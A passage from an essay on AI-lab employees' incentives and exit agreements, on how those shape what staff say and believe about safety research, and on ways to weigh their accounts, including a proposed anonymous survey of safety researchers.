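Those who stay have reasons to be careful about what they say. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred former employees from criticizing the company or acknowledging the ban. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but even an unused threat can keep people quiet. In 2024, OpenAI promised not to enforce these bans except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. In 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" still did so anonymously, although OpenAI and Anthropic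 had endorsed it. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

Money can also affect what people believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so it isn't surprising when staff conclude that their own company should win the race. An employee with millions of dollars in shares might sincerely come to think that a test suite is a better use of chips than a study of hidden goals, and we can't tell from her shares whether she is right.

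We should give more weight to statements made against the speaker's own interests, to accounts from people who did the work in question, and to details that others can check. Kahn's report that executives set the team's budget every quarter draws on people who did the work, and it can be checked, because OpenAI could easily disprove it with its own records if it were false. Leike's remark about "shiny products" is harder to check, although he was in a better position than almost anyone to make it.

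Safety researchers who still work at these companies could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing any secrets. An outside group could survey all of them anonymously about which projects they had stopped in the past year, who made each decision and what they worked on next. If most had left long studies because the experiments failed, reporting pressure would look much less important than if most had left to prepare for a launch.
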